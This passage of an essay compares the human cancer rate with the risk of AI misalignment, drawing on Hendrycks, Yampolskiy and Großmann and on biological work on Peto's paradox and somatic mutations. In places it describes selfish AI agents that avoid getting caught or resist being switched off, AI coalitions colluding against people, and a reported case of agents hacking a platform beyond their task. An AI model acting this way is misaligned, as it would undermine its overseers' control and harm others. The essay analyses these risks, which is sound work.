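Alexander has also written a much more hopeful account of the same struggle. In his parable *The Goddess of Everything Else* (2015), single cells that only consume and multiply join into bodies, because bodies multiply even better. The Goddess of Cancer then calls on each cell to defect. Many do, and animals fall sick with tumours, but others "held fast". The pattern repeats with animals and then with human tribes, and each time cooperation suffers losses and then spreads further. A parable isn't evidence, but this one shows that Alexander, who put cancer on a list of traps, also saw the survival of bodies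 as a reason for hope.

### Natural selection among AI systems

The most developed argument of this kind is in Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for evolution by natural selection. The members of a population must differ from one another, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes. AI agents meet all three, because companies adapt them to different jobs, developers build new versions from old ones, and customers copy the versions that work best.

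He calls an agent selfish if it tends to spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, while a competitor tells its agents not to get caught. The competitor's agents have more options, so they will usually earn more, and other companies will copy them. Agents that are awkward to switch off will likewise outlast those that are easy to switch off. This could happen without anyone wanting selfish AI, and it could happen quickly, since many generations of AI agents could pass within one human generation.

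Evolution also produces self-sacrifice. Sterile worker ants spend their lives serving the colony, and in some bacteria that live in long chains, roughly every tenth cell kills itself to supply the others with nitrogen. Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms behind such behaviour will not protect humans from AI.

The most important of them for cells is kinship. According to a rule worked out by the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a gene for helping others spreads when

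r × B > C,

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the one it helps, and r measures how closely the two are related. For two cells in the same body r is close to 1, so a cell's death pays off whenever the rest of the body gains more than the cell loses. For a human and an AI r is practically zero, and no benefit is large enough. (Hendrycks words the condition loosely, as a cost-benefit ratio that exceeds relatedness, but his conclusion is right.) Kinship could instead lead AIs to favour one another and neglect people.

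The other mechanisms also depend on people having something to offer. Reciprocity, the exchange of favours, works only while humans can do something useful for AI systems, and Hendrycks notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens. Competition between groups can reward cooperation within each group, but a group of AIs and humans will lose to a group of AIs alone unless the humans contribute something.

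Hendrycks never mentions cancer in making this case. He comes closest when he discusses conflict inside organisms. Gut bacteria, for instance, help people digest food in return for a place to live, but if antibiotics kill their competitors, some multiply out of control and make their host ill. He compares dangerous AI to an invasive species. This fits his argument better than a tumour would, because such a species arrives from outside and never shared the interests of the animals it displaces.

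Cancer also shows a limit to the argument. Human cells meet Lewontin's conditions too, because they mutate, their descendants inherit the mutations, and some clones grow faster than others. Selection therefore operates in every human body, but most people never receive a cancer diagnosis. Meeting the conditions guarantees only some selection. Hendrycks accepts this and says the open question is how intense the selection will be. He expects high intensity if AIs adapt quickly, vary widely and face fierce competition. The body limits all three. It grows from a single fertilised egg, so its cells start out nearly identical; they copy their DNA with few errors; and they need signals from their neighbours to divide. AI companies could impose comparable limits on their agents, but competitors who refused would gain an advantage, which is Hendrycks's main worry.

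Hendrycks's remedies closely resemble the body's. He recommends better training objectives, an "artificial conscience" that blocks harmful actions from within, tools for inspecting what happens inside an AI, government regulation, and a coalition of AIs that would act together against any member trying to seize power. Each has weaknesses, so he wants several layers with different weaknesses. Aktipis similarly calls cells' defences "the cellular conscience". So Hendrycks, the pessimist, mainly recommends the feature of the body that the optimist most admires. But he expects selection to keep producing ways around the safeguards, and he warns that a coalition of AIs might collude against the people it was meant to protect.

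He is also less fatalistic than his title suggests. In an appendix he writes that "some amount of misalignment is inevitable", and contrasts this with the view that any misalignment ends in doom. He expects people to lose influence gradually as competition weakens their position, but thinks that careful safety work and cooperation between countries could prevent this.

### Any error rate above zero

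Yampolskiy does draw that conclusion in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (2018), which compares AI safety with cybersecurity. Cybersecurity tries to reduce the number of successful attacks, whereas AI safety has to make sure that none succeeds. He thinks this standard is unattainable because "Every security system will eventually fail".

An earlier article explains why he sets the standard so high. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) reviewed reported AI failures and predicted that later ones would become steadily more frequent and more serious. They considered the failures of narrow systems, built for one kind of task, comparable to ordinary security breaches, but wrote that failures of general AI would have "a fundamentally different impact".

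The word "eventually" relies on the compounding formula. If the chance of failure on each occasion stays fixed above zero, failure becomes practically certain over enough occasions. A system with a 1% chance of disaster each year has a 63% chance of at least one disaster in a century and a 99.996% chance in a thousand years.

But the result changes if the risk keeps falling. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every year. The yearly risks then add up to 2%, and the chance that a disaster ever happens is about 2%. Failure is certain only if the yearly risks add up without limit. Yampolskiy needs to show that people could never learn from small failures fast enough to keep the total limited. His prediction of growing failures gives him some support if it is right, and so does the fact that the yearly risk of cancer climbs steeply with age.

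In an interview with Info-Tech Research Group, he compared the search for permanently safe AI to the search for a perpetual motion machine and put the chances of success at "close to zero". *Don't Build Gods*, an episode of The Great Simplification podcast on which he was a guest, presents safe general superintelligence as "a mathematical impossibility". The comparison to perpetual motion makes the argument look stronger than it is, because perpetual motion would violate the conservation of energy, and no known law of that kind forbids a machine from working safely for a very long time.

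*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) includes several mathematical results showing that, for sufficiently general kinds of AI system, no procedure can decide in every case whether the system satisfies a given alignment property. This means that nobody can certify every system as safe, but it doesn't show that every system will do harm. Similarly, a doctor can't certify that a newborn will never get cancer, but that doesn't mean every newborn will get it.

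Yampolskiy's confidence is also hard to reconcile with his own caution. Altchek's *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance AI wipes us out* reports his estimate alongside a survey of 2,700 AI researchers that put the chance at about 5%. When Info-Tech's interviewer asked why he did not choose 100%, he answered that "I could be wrong" and that someone might find a mistake in his arguments. A 99.9% estimate leaves very little room for such a mistake. If he gave his argument a 5% chance of being flawed, and put the risk at 50% if it was, his estimate would have to fall to 97.5%. That would still be alarming, but it would raise the chance of survival from 0.1% to 2.5%.

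### Rare failures at scale

Großmann agrees with Yampolskiy that very rare failures may not be rare enough, and gives three reasons. People may use a system so often that even a tiny failure rate produces many failures. An AI that copies itself could turn one failure into many. And competition may favour agents that drift away from what people intended, for which Großmann cites Hendrycks. The growth of a tumour fits all three reasons, although Großmann does not use cancer as an example.

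Großmann's practical conclusion is quite different from Yampolskiy's. Some organisations want to stop AI development until someone solves the alignment problem. Großmann thinks that the solution may never come, and that waiting for it could delay measures people already need, such as monitoring AI's effects on society after its release, holding deployers responsible, and helping institutions recover from harm. These measures would make little sense if people were certain not to survive the first serious failure.

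### A healthy machine with the wrong goal

A further objection applies to optimists and pessimists alike. Comparing misalignment to a disease suggests that health is the normal state, and that an AI system will behave well once people have found and removed whatever is wrong with it. But an AI can work perfectly and still have a terrible goal. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which would turn everything on Earth into paperclips if it could. It has no malfunction for anyone to cure. (Hendrycks doubts that such an obsessive AI would do well among competitors with more sensible goals, but agrees that an AI can be dangerous without being faulty.)

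The objection is a good one. Health isn't simply the body's default, since it takes constant work, but biologists at least know roughly what a healthy liver cell should do. People have no equally clear standard for AI. Großmann argues that human values conflict, change over time, and may change further under AI's influence, so there may be no single target for alignment. Cancer is a failure to keep cells to an existing standard, whereas AI developers also have to choose the standard, and the cancer rate contains no information about how likely they are to choose badly.

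This makes the outlook worse but weakens the argument from cancer. AI agents that never defected could still cause a catastrophe if they all served the wrong goal. A pessimist who worries mainly about wrong goals would have just as much reason to worry if the human cancer rate were zero.

### The pessimistic argument in full

Nobody among these writers defends the whole argument from the cancer rate, but their separate claims fit together as follows:

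1. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to stop cells from defecting, and about 39 in 100 Americans still get cancer.
2. People will not build better defences for AI agents than evolution built for cells.
3. Some AI agents will therefore be misaligned, whatever people do.
4. Given enough occasions, a misaligned agent will at some point cause a serious failure.
5. One serious failure by a powerful AI would be enough to lose everything.

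Therefore people cannot safely run large populations of powerful AI agents.

The first premise is true, but the cancer rate partly reflects smoking and other avoidable causes, so it makes the body's defences look worse than they are. The second is a guess, because a designer with foresight may be able to do things that natural selection cannot. It also depends on the assumption that natural selection prevented as much cancer as it could.

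The third premise is the most secure, and it doesn't depend on the first two. Hendrycks argues for it from competition between companies, and Großmann from the limits of testing and training. The fourth premise is Yampolskiy's, and it holds unless the risks shrink quickly enough.

### From some failure to total loss

Only the fifth premise turns a prediction of failures into a prediction of ruin, and the human body is a poor example of it. Some failure is certain in every body, since each division adds about six new mutations, but very few mutations lead to anything worse:

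| Event | Average number in an American life |
|---|---|
| New mutations | 60 quadrillion |
| Malignancies | 0.49 |
| Deaths from cancer | 0.17 |

Most people are never diagnosed with cancer, and more than half of those who are will die of something else. Even ten quadrillion cell divisions are not "enough occasions" to make cancer certain, let alone a fatal one.

A pessimist could reasonably reply that many people avoid cancer only because they die of something else first, and that almost everyone would get it if they lived twice as long. The body's defences need to last one lifetime, but people presumably want to stay safe from AI for as long as there are people, so the 39% rate is less reassuring than it looks.

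If this answer is right, a serious failure is more likely, but the first one would not necessarily be fatal. Some failures have already happened and were far from fatal. Großmann describes the recent case in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but carried on, and one of them reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The agents were plainly misaligned, but people were able to investigate and respond. They might not get that chance with an AI capable enough to prevent anyone from stopping it. How likely such an AI is depends on what future systems can do and how much control people give them, and the cancer rate does not help us estimate either.

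## The case that the rate shows how much cancer selection tolerates

The argument from failure assumes that natural selection prevented as much cancer as it could. Many evolutionary biologists think it did something more limited. Selection favours bodies that leave more descendants, and a defence against cancer spreads only if it helps them do so. Once the remaining cancers cost few descendants, or a further defence would cost more than it saved, suppression stops improving. On this reading the human cancer rate is neither the lowest a body could achieve nor a failed attempt to reach zero. (Selection has no preferences. To say that it "tolerates" a level of cancer means only that cancer at that level no longer leads to better defences.)

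### Where suppression stops

Leonard Nunney of the University of California, Riverside, has developed this idea in detail. His *The real war on cancer* (2013) argues that when a species evolves to be larger or longer-lived, some of its tissues become more prone to cancer. Animals with those cancers leave fewer descendants, so inherited variants that make the cancers rarer tend to spread. The new defences usually protect the tissue where cancer did the most damage.

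Nunney (2020), in *Resolving Peto’s paradox*, gives a rough threshold for this process. Selection can act against a particular cancer when the cancer reduces fitness, the average number of descendants, by more than about

1 / (2N_e),

where N_e is the effective population size, roughly the number of animals that contribute to the next generation. With an N_e of 10,000, the threshold is one part in 20,000. Below that, chance has more influence than selection on whether a protective variant spreads.

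The threshold is too low to explain the human cancer rate by itself. According to *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression* (2025), 5.9% of American women and 3.5% of men developed cancer before age 50, and older people also help their children and grandchildren survive. If only one in a hundred of those early cancers prevented a person from having any descendants, the loss of fitness would still be about nine times the threshold, although it would be spread over many kinds of cancer. Selection is weaker in old age, when most cancers occur, but something else probably limits cancer suppression too.

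The most likely reason selection tolerates some cancer is that stronger defences would harm an animal's fitness in other ways. *Comparative Oncology* (2020) gives three reasons why evolution has not solved cancer. Energy spent on defence is not available for growth or reproduction, environments change faster than bodies adapt, and a trait that helps in one way can do harm in another. *Cancer susceptibility and reproductive trade-offs* (Boddy, Kokko and colleagues, 2015) models the conflict between cancer defences and traits that help an animal compete to reproduce, such as early breeding and high fertility. *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (Dujon, Biro and colleagues, 2025) cites a prediction that intense competition within a species leads to more cancer. It adds that predators might stop prey from evolving better cancer defences if those defences made the prey easier to catch.

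How much cancer selection tolerates should also depend on which organ a tumour damages. *How is the evolution of tumour resistance at organ-scale impacted* (2018) reports a computer simulation in which organs that mattered less for survival and reproduction evolved much weaker resistance than the organs that mattered most.

Selection shaped the defences under past conditions. Today's rate of 39 in 100 is what those defences produce in people who smoke, live long and see doctors often, so it is not itself the level that selection tolerated. A biologist could also call any cancer rate "tolerated" after the fact, so the idea needs predictions that could turn out false. Its main prediction is that species with more cell divisions have evolved a lower rate of cancer per division.

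### A mouse and a human

In the 1970s the epidemiologist Richard Peto noticed that humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, yet do not get vastly more cancer. This is Peto's paradox. Weinberg's textbook, as quoted by BioNumbers, puts the number of cell divisions in a mouse's life at about 10^11, against 10^16 for a human. If a mouse had the same lifetime risk as an American, the comparison would be:

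| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Body weight | 20 g | 60 kg |
| Lifespan | 2 years | 80 years |
| Cell divisions in a lifetime | 10^11 | 10^16 |
| Malignancies per lifetime | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Divisions per malignancy | 200 billion | 20 quadrillion |

The human cancer rate per cell division would be 100,000 times lower than the mouse's. A person whose cells failed as often as a mouse's would develop about 49,000 cancers. If mouse cells were as reliable as human ones, about one mouse in 200,000 would ever get cancer. The gap would still be enormous if the mouse's lifetime risk were half or double the human's.

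The factor of 100,000 probably understates how much the defences had to improve, because mutations accumulate. In Nunney's model, the lifetime risk p of a particular cancer is approximately

p = C(ukt)^M,

where C is the number of cells at risk, u the chance per division of a mutation that helps to cause the cancer, k the number of divisions a year, t the number of years, and M the number of such mutations the cancer needs. A human has 3,000 times the mouse's weight and 40 times its lifespan. For a cancer that needs three mutations, with everything else unchanged, the risk would be 3,000 × 40^3 times as high, or 192 million times. (The formula holds only while p is small, and a real risk can't go above 100%.)

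Nunney imagined a mouse with a 1% lifetime risk each of bowel, liver and oesophageal cancer, and scaled it up to human size and lifespan. All three risks rose to 100%, even when he allowed for the slower metabolism of larger animals. Without that allowance, the bowel cancer risk would return to 1% if the mutation rate fell 578-fold, if the immune system missed only seven cancer cells in a billion, or if the cancer required about eleven more mutations. With the full allowance, about five more mutations would be enough. Nunney considers the required changes in mutation rate and immunity far larger than anything biologists have observed, so he favours extra genetic controls.

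Comparisons within species support him. Big dogs get more cancer than small dogs, and tall people get more than short people, roughly as the model predicts. Members of one species share much the same defences, so a larger body simply means more cells at risk. Separate species have had time to evolve different defences, and most of the effect of size disappears when they are compared.

### Zoo records

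Testing the paradox properly requires cancer rates for many species, and most of the data comes from animals that died in zoos. For *Cancer risk across mammals* (2021), Vincze, Colchero and colleagues collected records of 110,148 adult mammals from 191 species, including post-mortem findings for 11,840 animals. They counted a cancer only if the pathologist thought it had contributed to the death. The proportion of deaths with such a cancer ranged from zero in 47 species to 57% in the kowari, a small Australian marsupial.

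Body mass explained less than 1% of the variation between species in the risk of dying of cancer. Species with twice the body mass had about a 3% lower risk, for example 3.71% instead of 3.82%. Species with twice the adult life expectancy had about a 25% higher risk. Neither effect was statistically significant. Diet had a clearer effect, and mammals that often eat other mammals had the highest risk.

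*Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* (Compton, Harris and colleagues, 2023) used 16,049 post-mortem records of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians from 292 species, with at least 20 animals per species. It counted malignancies whether or not they had killed the animal. In the average mammal species, about 10% of animals had one. Longer pregnancies went with less cancer. After adjusting for gestation time, larger species had slightly more cancer, with each tenfold increase in body mass adding 0.68 percentage points to the share of animals with a malignancy. The final version, *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025), also found a link between mass and malignancy only after this adjustment.

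Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, took 263 species from the same data and declared the paradox false. They modelled the number of malignancies in each species, allowing for the number of animals examined, instead of comparing percentages. Larger species had more cancer in all four groups. In birds and mammals, malignancy rose roughly as body mass to the power of 0.126. If all cells carried the same risk, the power would be close to 1 while cancer remained rare. At 0.126, an animal with 3,000 times the mass of a mouse would have 2.7 times as much cancer, instead of 3,000 times.

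That small increase caused most of the argument that followed. In *Paradoxical indeed* (2025), Compton, Vincze and colleagues replied that Peto had never claimed there was no relationship. His puzzle was why humans don't have many orders of magnitude more cancer than mice, and a modest increase doesn't solve it. In *Peto’s paradox’s relevance is off the scale* (2025), Simons pointed out that Butler's own estimates rise only from about 2.5% to about 7% over the range of body sizes.

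The critics are right about the size of the effect, and Butler and colleagues, like them, attribute it to the evolution of better control of cell growth in larger birds and mammals. They estimate that the rapid evolution of large size in the Asian elephant's ancestry went with a 56% reduction in malignancy, to the level expected of an animal a tenth as heavy, such as a tiger.

Dujon and colleagues reanalysed seven datasets with methods that better account for small samples. In mammals, malignancy rose weakly with body mass, while deaths from cancer fell weakly. Some of these results disappeared when they varied the number of animals examined per species, and they consider the paradox unresolved. Deaths are the better measure of how much cancer selection tolerates, because a tumour that never weakens or kills an animal has little effect on how many descendants the animal leaves.

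In February 2026, *Divergent understandings in comparative oncology*, by Compton, Boddy and colleagues, continued the dispute by calling the statistical model in Butler's work deeply flawed. It argued that the model adds a fixed number of cancers however many animals the vets examined. This criticism is doubtful, because the kind of regression Butler and colleagues describe normally multiplies the expected number of cancers instead of adding to it. The paper's reanalysis also found no link between past changes in body size and malignancy. But with only 87 mammal and 76 bird species in the data, neither side can be confident about small effects.

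By 2026, the two sides disagreed about whether body size has a small effect on cancer or almost none, and about which finding should be called Peto's paradox. An August 2026 review, *Mechanistic Insights into Wildlife Cancer and Conservation Strategies*, still defines the paradox as the absence of any upward trend in cancer with size or lifespan, but it describes the evidence as showing only that cancer does not increase in proportion to either. This weaker claim is enough for the argument about tolerance.

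Captivity may distort all these figures. Compton and colleagues noticed that four of the species with the fewest tumours, including grey squirrels, were wild animals whose bodies London Zoo had recovered from its grounds. But every cell could carry the same risk only if the bias were hiding a difference of several thousandfold.

### Elephants and bowhead whales

*Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis et al., 2015) reports that elephants have about 100 times as many cells as humans, and whales about 1,000 times as many. Biologists have found a different defence against cancer in each.

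Elephants carry 19 extra copies of TP53, a gene that can make a damaged cell kill itself, and the system it controls is unusually active in them (*Divergent evolution of hepatocellular carcinoma genomes in chimpanzees and humans*, 2025). How well this protects them is less certain, since estimates of malignancy in Asian elephants range from 0.4% to 14.6% in the studies that Compton and colleagues cite.

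The bowhead whale can weigh more than 80 tonnes and live for over 200 years. Firsanov, Zacher and colleagues, in *Evidence for improved DNA repair in long-lived bowhead whale* (2025), tested how many genetic changes its cells need before they become cancerous. Earlier work on fibroblasts, a type of connective-tissue cell, had found that mouse cells need two changes and human cells five. Despite the whale's size and lifespan, its cells needed fewer changes than human cells. Better DNA repair protected them instead. Whale cells mended broken DNA more often and more accurately than human, cow or mouse cells, and gained fewer mutations.

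Part of the explanation seems to be a protein called CIRBP, which is abundant in bowhead tissue and almost undetectable in most other mammals tested. When the researchers put the whale's version into human cells, those cells repaired their DNA better. *Insights into a long life without cancer* (Paniagua and Joyce, 2026) discusses whether medicine could use such mechanisms to reduce cancer in people. The evidence so far comes mainly from fibroblasts, whereas most human cancers start in epithelial cells, and better repair in cultured cells doesn't show that people would get fewer cancers.

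The whale fits poorly with Nunney's view that extra genetic controls explain most of the paradox. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* (2026) also notes that the number of mutations in body cells varies only threefold across mammals, while body mass varies 40,000-fold. Slower mutation therefore seems to explain part of the paradox.

For the comparison with AI, the more important point is that the rate can be changed, and by more than one route. If elephants have the same lifetime cancer risk as Americans, live about as long, and have cells that divide as often, their cancer rate per cell division would be 100 times lower than the human rate. A human body with that rate would have a lifetime risk of about 0.5%. If elephant cells divide more slowly, in line with their metabolism, the figure would be nearer 2%. The assumption of equal risk is shaky, but the human rate does not look like a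 biological minimum.

### The same pattern inside one body

Human tissues differ greatly in how often their stem cells divide, so they offer another test. Noble, Kaltz and Hochberg (2015), in *Peto's paradox and human cancers*, reanalysed the much-debated data on stem-cell divisions and cancer risk. They found that a tissue with ten times as many divisions had about 3.4 times as much cancer, rather than the ten times expected if every division carried the same risk.

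They then removed cancers in high-risk groups, such as lung cancer in smokers, and added a few other types. For the resulting 27 types, a curve fitted to the data levelled off at a lifetime risk of about 0.5% per type, with a plausible range of 0.3% to 1.3%. The risk per stem-cell division, by contrast, varied nearly 10,000-fold. It was lowest in the small intestine, whose lining renews itself constantly, and highest in bone and the thyroid, where stem cells seldom divide.

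Selection could produce this pattern by strengthening each tissue's defences until its cancers had little effect on how many descendants people left. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from comparing species. A straight line that never levels off fits the data equally well, and Noble and colleagues prefer the curve because it makes more biological sense. Deaths from other causes could also produce a plateau, because they remove people who might later have developed the cancer. The data leave out breast and prostate cancer, both very common, and bowel cancer has a lifetime risk of about 4% in the United States, well above the supposed ceiling. It is safer to conclude that tissues with more cell divisions have much better protection per division than that selection holds every tissue to the same limit.

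### A lower rate and an unchanged risk

The per-division rate is about 100,000 times lower in animals the size of a human than in animals the size of a mouse, because larger, longer-lived animals needed a lower rate. A system that fails too often today may therefore be able to become far more reliable if something makes reliability worth having. This difference is better evidence for optimism than the figure of one in 20 quadrillion alone, which is the rate for only one species.

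Pessimists can point out that although cells became 100,000 times more reliable, individuals were hardly any safer from cancer, because evolution also produced bigger bodies and longer lives that offset the improvement. If AI developers respond to more reliable systems by giving them more work and more freedom, the number of serious failures could likewise stay the same however good the systems become.

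Selection acts on how many descendants an animal leaves, whereas people also care about cancer at 75, and this difference accounts for much of the disease. It also weakens the arguments on both sides. Pessimists can no longer treat 39 in 100 as the best that hundreds of millions of years of selection could achieve, because selection was not favouring a rate of zero. For the same reason, the large improvement that selection has produced doesn't allow optimists to assume it will continue until people are satisfied.

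### What AI developers would tolerate

For AI, the tolerated failure rate similarly depends on who decides what is low enough and what they lose when a system fails. An AI company will usually keep paying for safeguards until the next one costs more than it saves the company. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. It is worth buying because it prevents $10 million of expected damage a year. But if the company would have to pay for only a fifth of the damage, the safeguard would save it only $2 million a year, so the company won't buy it. Liability laws, insurance and customers who leave after an accident all raise the company's share of the damage, which lowers the failure rate it tolerates.

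Competition, by contrast, pushes the tolerated failure rate up. An animal that puts a lot of energy into cancer defence may lose out to one that breeds sooner, and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Hendrycks worries about selection among AI systems, and the same worry applies to the companies that build them. It suggests that the tolerated rate will depend less on what any one developer considers acceptable than on how much failure its rivals can allow without consequences. Rules that bind every company would reduce that pressure, because no company would fall behind its rivals by being careful.

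Selection also acts only weakly against cancers that appear after most reproduction is over. Similarly, harms that appear years after a product has made its money may have little effect on the company that sold it. Developers would therefore tolerate slow harms most, unless someone makes them pay for those harms later.

Developers have one great advantage over natural selection. They can estimate the damage from an accident that has never occurred and pay to prevent it, while selection can respond only to deaths that have already happened. Developers can also deliberately set the failure rate they tolerate, for instance by requiring evidence that a system fails less often than a stated limit before it is released. Whether they choose a strict limit depends on how much weight they give to people outside the company, and we can't infer that from evolution.

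## Which events should be counted as failures

A developer who wants to limit how often an AI system fails must first decide what counts as a failure, and the cancer figures depend on the same choice. One in 20 quadrillion and 39 in 100 both count diagnosed invasive cancers. Diagnosis comes late in a process that begins with one altered cell and can end in death, so the body would look far less reliable if we counted earlier events, and more reliable if we counted only deaths.

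### Mutant clones in healthy tissue

The earliest event that could reasonably count as a failure is a driver mutation, which helps a cell's descendants outgrow their neighbours. Biologists knew these mutations mainly from tumours until Martincorena, Roshan and colleagues searched for them in healthy skin in *High burden and pervasive positive selection of somatic mutations* (2015). They took 234 tiny samples from the eyelids of four people aged 55 to 73 and sequenced 74 cancer genes in each sample. To estimate how many of the mutations were drivers, they compared those that change a protein with those that don't. If neither kind affected growth, they would appear in the proportions expected by chance, so an excess of protein-changing mutations in a gene shows that clones carrying them have spread.

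Between 18% and 32% of the skin cells had a driver mutation. Each square centimetre contained about 140 such mutations, and the skin still worked normally.

Driver mutations are also common in tissue that, unlike the eyelid, gets no sun. *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age* (Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues, 2018) examined the oesophagus in nine deceased organ donors aged 20 to 75. Its cells had only about a tenth as many mutations as sun-exposed skin, but driver mutations were even more common. In the middle-aged and elderly donors, mutations in the gene NOTCH1 affected 12% to 80% of cells, compared with 1% to 6% in the three donors under 40. Mutations in TP53, the gene that can make a damaged cell kill itself, affected 2% to 37% of cells in the older group.

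The researchers estimated that 17 square centimetres of this lining contained about 3,900 driver mutations, or 230 per square centimetre. If the whole lining measures 100 square centimetres, one oesophagus has about 23,000. Dividing that by the body's 10^16 cell divisions gives one driver mutation per 430 billion divisions. That is about 47,000 times the rate for malignancies, even though the count excludes every other organ. Yet *Variation in cancer risk among tissues* (Tomasetti and Vogelstein, 2015) puts the lifetime risk of oesophageal cancer at only 0.51%, or one cancer for every 4.5 million driver mutations.

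In a newer and much larger study, *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale*, Lawson, Abascal and colleagues (2025) analysed cheek swabs from 1,042 volunteers with a method accurate enough to detect a mutation in a single DNA molecule. They found more than 62,000 driver mutations, and in older people 10% to 20% of cheek cells had a driver mutation. *From chronic airway injury to lung cancer*, a 2026 review, describes evidence that clones with such mutations appear in the oesophagus from early childhood.

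A driver mutation is not always a step towards cancer, however. NOTCH1 mutations are much more common in the healthy oesophagus of middle-aged people than in oesophageal cancers, only about 10% of which have them. *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium* (Abby, Dentro and colleagues, 2023) found that in mice these mutations help clones to spread but hinder tumour growth. Some cells that escape normal controls on growth may therefore make the body slightly safer. TP53 mutations, by contrast, are more common in cancers. Lawson's study found them in about 3% of older people's cheek cells, whereas 69% of head and neck cancers have one.

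### Tumours that nobody finds

Some clones become microscopic cancers that never make anyone ill. The best evidence comes from autopsies of people who died of other causes. Bell and colleagues' 2015 review of such studies, *Prevalence of incidental prostate cancer*, estimated that 5% of men under 30 and 59% of men over 79 had undiagnosed prostate cancer. Only 2–3% of American men die of the disease.

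The gap between cancers present and cancers diagnosed is even wider for the thyroid. In 1985 Harach and colleagues cut the thyroids of 101 Finns into thin slices at autopsy and found small cancers in 36% of them. Tomasetti and Vogelstein give the lifetime risk of a thyroid cancer diagnosis in the United States as 1.08%. Doctors find more of these small cancers when they search harder, which helps explain why rich countries diagnose thyroid cancer much more often than poor ones.

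Registries also leave out some tumours that doctors do find, including most in situ cancers and the two most common skin cancers. Basal cell carcinoma invades nearby tissue, so it is malignant, but registries seldom record it because it is very common and rarely fatal. Its lifetime risk is about 30%. If it occurred independently of other cancers, including it would raise the lifetime risk of cancer from 39% to about 57%, and the per-division rate from one in 20 quadrillion to one in 12 quadrillion.

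| Event | People affected |
|---|---|
| A cell with a driver mutation | Practically everyone, from childhood |
| A spreading clone in healthy tissue | Practically everyone by middle age |
| A cancer that nobody notices | More than half of men over 79, in the prostate alone |
| A diagnosed invasive cancer | 39% over a lifetime |
| Death from cancer | 17% over a lifetime |

People can make the body look like a failure by choosing a row near the top of the table, or like a success by choosing the last. Counting diagnoses is a reasonable compromise because a diagnosis usually marks a growth that has escaped local control, but the count depends partly on how hard doctors look for cancer.

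### Chance or environment

Some diagnosed cancers may not be failures of the body's own controls. If tobacco, sunlight and infections cause most diagnosed cancers, the rate of 39 in 100 depends as much on how people live as on how well their cells cooperate.

Tomasetti and Vogelstein started a long dispute about this when they compared the lifetime number of stem-cell divisions in 31 tissues with the risk of cancer in each. They found a correlation of about 0.80. Its square, about 65%, is the share of the variation between tissues that the number of divisions can account for. They attributed this share to "bad luck", meaning random copying errors. As supporting evidence, the European Society for Medical Oncology reports that the human colon has about four times as many stem-cell divisions as the small intestine and much more cancer, whereas in mice the small intestine has more of both.

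Many people took this to mean that bad luck causes two-thirds of cancers, but the correlation only helps explain why one tissue gets more cancer than another. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, objected that the analysis gave too much weight to very rare cancers, left out some common ones, such as breast cancer, and used cancer risks only from the United States. Colorectal cancer was once rare in Japan but became four times as common in two decades, far too fast for a change in the number of cell divisions to be a likely cause.

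*Substantial contribution of extrinsic risk factors to cancer development* (Wu, Powers and colleagues, 2016) uses a thought experiment to show why the correlation cannot separate chance from environment. If nuclear fallout quadrupled the risk of every cancer, radiation would be responsible for at least three-quarters of all cases. But the correlation would stay the same, because the risk in every tissue would rise by the same factor.

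Wu and colleagues made their own estimates of how much copying errors contribute to cancer. In one, they plotted each cancer's risk against the number of stem-cell divisions in its tissue and drew a line through the cancers with the lowest risk for their number of divisions. They took this line as the maximum risk that copying errors alone could produce. For most types of cancer, over 90% of the risk lay above the line. They also calculated the risk from copying errors directly, assuming that each division had a 1 in 100 million chance of mutating a given driver gene. If one mutation were enough to cause cancer, almost everyone would get nearly every type. If three were necessary, copying errors would explain only a small part of the actual risk. They combined several methods and concluded that such internal causes contribute less than about 10% to 30% of lifetime risk.

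Both methods have serious weaknesses. The direct calculation is very sensitive to the mutation rate. Calabrese and Shibata's colon equation uses a chance of disruption 300 times as high for each control pathway. For a cancer that needs three mutations, a 300-fold change alters a small predicted risk by a factor of 27 million.

Replying to Wu in *Overestimating the Role of Environment in Cancers*, Noble, Kaltz and colleagues (2016) pointed out that the method attributes nearly all bone and brain cancers to outside causes, although these cancers have no known links with lifestyle. They argued that it overlooks differences between tissues. A bone cancer, for example, may lie far above the line because bone has weaker defences than the small intestine, even if no carcinogen is involved. Wu's method would count that cancer as environmental, although weak defences are what people judging the body's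 controls want to measure.

### Shares of mutations and shares of cases

In 2017, Tomasetti, Li and Vogelstein examined data on 17 types of cancer in 69 countries and again found a correlation of about 0.80 between stem-cell divisions and cancer incidence. According to BioNumbers' *Fraction of mutations in cancers occurring in the UK*, they estimated that 66% of the mutations in British cancers came from copying errors, 29% from the environment and 5% from inheritance. They also accepted an estimate by the charity Cancer Research UK that 42% of the same cancers were preventable.

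These percentages are compatible because a cancer usually needs several mutations. In The ASCO Post's *Recognizing Major Role of Random Mutations in Causing Cancer*, Vogelstein gives the example of a cancer that needs three mutations, two caused by copying errors and one by an environmental factor. Avoiding the environmental factor would prevent the cancer entirely, even though most of its mutations were random.

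Suppose that every cancer needs three mutations, and that each mutation independently has a chance e of coming from the environment. A case is unpreventable only if all three have some other source, so the preventable share is

1 − (1 − e)^3.

This simple formula gives a fair approximation for the two individual cancers that The ASCO Post discusses, but not for all cancers together:

| | Mutations from the environment | Preventable cases, from the formula | Preventable cases, from studies of populations |
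|---|---|---|---|
| Lung adenocarcinoma | 65% | 96% | nearly 90% |
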